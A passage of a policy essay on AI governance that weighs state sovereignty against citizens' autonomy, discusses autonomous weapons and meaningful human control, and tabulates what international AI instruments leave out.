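Sovereignty in this sense can serve citizens well. The panel describes translation software that changed a sentence in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, from "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" to "You have been given intravenous insecticides". A patient who reads that can't make an informed choice about her treatment. A foreign company has little commercial reason to fix translation errors in a language with 7 to 9 million speakers, but a regional developer might. In New Delhi, Modi similarly listed national sovereignty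 among his principles for AI and explained it as people's right to their own data.

A state's autonomy conflicts with that of its citizens when the state takes for itself the power a foreign AI supplier had over them. Suppose a government replaces an American assistant with a national one, stores every conversation in the capital and trains the assistant to avoid certain subjects. The country now depends less on foreign suppliers. But a citizen who could once ask the American assistant about a banned protest has lost that source, and the police can read what she asks the national one. In Pettit's terms, her master is now the state, which can arrest her, rather than a distant supplier.

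China's draft rules for chatbots show that a state can protect and restrict its citizens at the same time. Its internet regulator published the draft in December 2025 to cover systems that imitate human personality. Providers would be forbidden from designing them to replace users' social lives or create dependence, and would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. These rules would help the widower more directly than anything in the AI Act. The draft would also require the chatbots' content to respect official values, so it would limit companies' power over users' opinions while preserving the state's power over them.

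A milder conflict can arise in democracies. A government that has spent billions on domestic data centres will want people to use them, and may press its ministries to automate. Officials would then delegate to AI faster in the name of national independence. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers computing power, defence, security and governance, and computing power and defence could plausibly attract more money than governance.

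Legal exemptions make the conflict worse. The Council of Europe's convention and the AI Act both have exemptions for national security, and the AI Act also excludes systems used only for military or defence purposes. Citizens therefore have the least protection where the state is most likely to invoke its own autonomy. Governments insisted on these exemptions because they didn't want judges or foreign inspectors examining secret systems. Their concern is understandable, but the exemptions leave oversight to national law and parliaments, which vary widely.

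One way to judge a claim to sovereignty is to ask whether citizens can challenge the new system more easily than the old one. If a domestic system wrongly refuses a woman a pension, she may be able to take the pension office to a local court, which would be an improvement on writing to a company in another country. If she can't, she gains little autonomy from the switch to a domestic system.

### Autonomous weapons

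The decision to kill is the one states most often say should not be handed to a machine. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says autonomous weapons are commonly understood to be weapons that, once activated, identify, select and attack targets without human intervention.

The case against delegating decisions to machines is unusually strong for the use of lethal force in war. Death is irreversible, and the people killed never agreed to let a machine decide, so the freedom to delegate does not justify it. The laws of war also require judgements for which someone must be able to answer in court, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

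There are arguments against banning all autonomous weapons. A ship under attack may have only seconds to shoot down a missile, and navies have used automatic guns for this for decades. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, exhaustion or revenge, which don't affect machines. If an autonomous weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, banning it could lead to more deaths. For these reasons, many governments favour prohibiting some autonomous weapons, such as those whose effects people can't adequately predict or control, and regulating the rest.

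A requirement of human control also raises the ministry's problem, with lives at stake. If an officer has to approve 80 targets in an hour, she has 45 seconds for each, including time to read the screen. Although she approves each target, the system has largely chosen who dies. A useful rule would have to cover how much she knows about each target, how long she has and whether her superiors accept her refusals. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but did not specify any of these conditions.

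Fully autonomous weapons are reportedly already in use while the talks continue. In his September speech, Türk said he was horrified by reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians the month before, and he called for an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement. Kumari writes in *UN rights chief warns unchecked AI can pose 'existential risk' to humanity* that Ukraine has reportedly tested such weapons too.

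Most states have said they want rules on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 of them voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the Red Cross had asked for a treaty by 2026. But the main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

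On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, which experts have two years to draft. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that the governments left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. The decision is progress, since governments had mostly agreed at earlier meetings to keep talking, but armies may have bought many autonomous drones before the rules are finished.

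Less formal efforts have run into the same resistance. About a third of the countries at a February 2026 summit on military AI endorsed a declaration, but the United States and China, the two largest military powers, did not (Reuters, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). The two countries did agree in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement may have been possible because neither president gave up anything he wanted, but it shows that rivals can identify a decision that neither will delegate to AI.

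### What the instruments leave out

| Instrument | Surrender of autonomy | Abuse of AI | Concentration of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Principles | Agency and oversight, in general terms | Names intentional misuse | Little |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Most explicit about ceding control | Rejects mass surveillance and social scoring | Calls for fair access |
| Council of Europe convention | Individual autonomy, through measures each state chooses | Protects rights and democratic institutions | Only where it threatens democracy |
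| EU AI Act | Oversight of listed high-risk uses | Bans several practices outright | Little |
| Global Digital Compact | Human oversight, in general terms | General commitments | Help for poorer countries |
| September appeal | Only in the word "direction" | Testing and incident reports | Access for all regions |
| Paris Call | Nothing specific | Evaluation for dangerous misuse | Little |

Abuse is the best covered of the three, partly because lawyers know how to write rules against it. Governments can also prohibit it without giving up anything they value, unless they commit it themselves, in which case national security exemptions often apply.

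The texts treat concentration mainly as unequal access, and propose training, funds and cheaper computing power as remedies. These measures can help a country use AI without giving it any say over the companies that make the technology. Governments' power over those companies comes mostly from competition law, which national authorities enforce and which was not designed to stop a supplier from dominating a ministry.

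International agreements use some of their strongest language about the surrender of decisions to AI, but impose some of their weakest duties there. The binding rules on oversight apply mainly where an organisation uses AI to make decisions about other people. They offer little to a person who gradually hands over her own decisions, which may be right, since a law against that would restrict the freedom to delegate. The lack of rules on public bodies' dependence on AI is harder to defend. For example, the AI Act requires that an official be able to stop a ministry's AI system, but not that the ministry still be able to make payments once the system is stopped.

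EU law already has a partial model for such a duty. Since January 2025, banks have had to prepare exit strategies for the outside computer services that support their important functions, so that they can leave a supplier without disrupting their business. A bank can comply by switching to another supplier's AI, so the rule guards against dependence on one company but not on AI in general. A version for public offices would also have to require enough trained people to keep the most urgent payments going by hand. Governments would have to pay these staff every year for work that AI could do more cheaply, and none has so far offered to do so in an international agreement.
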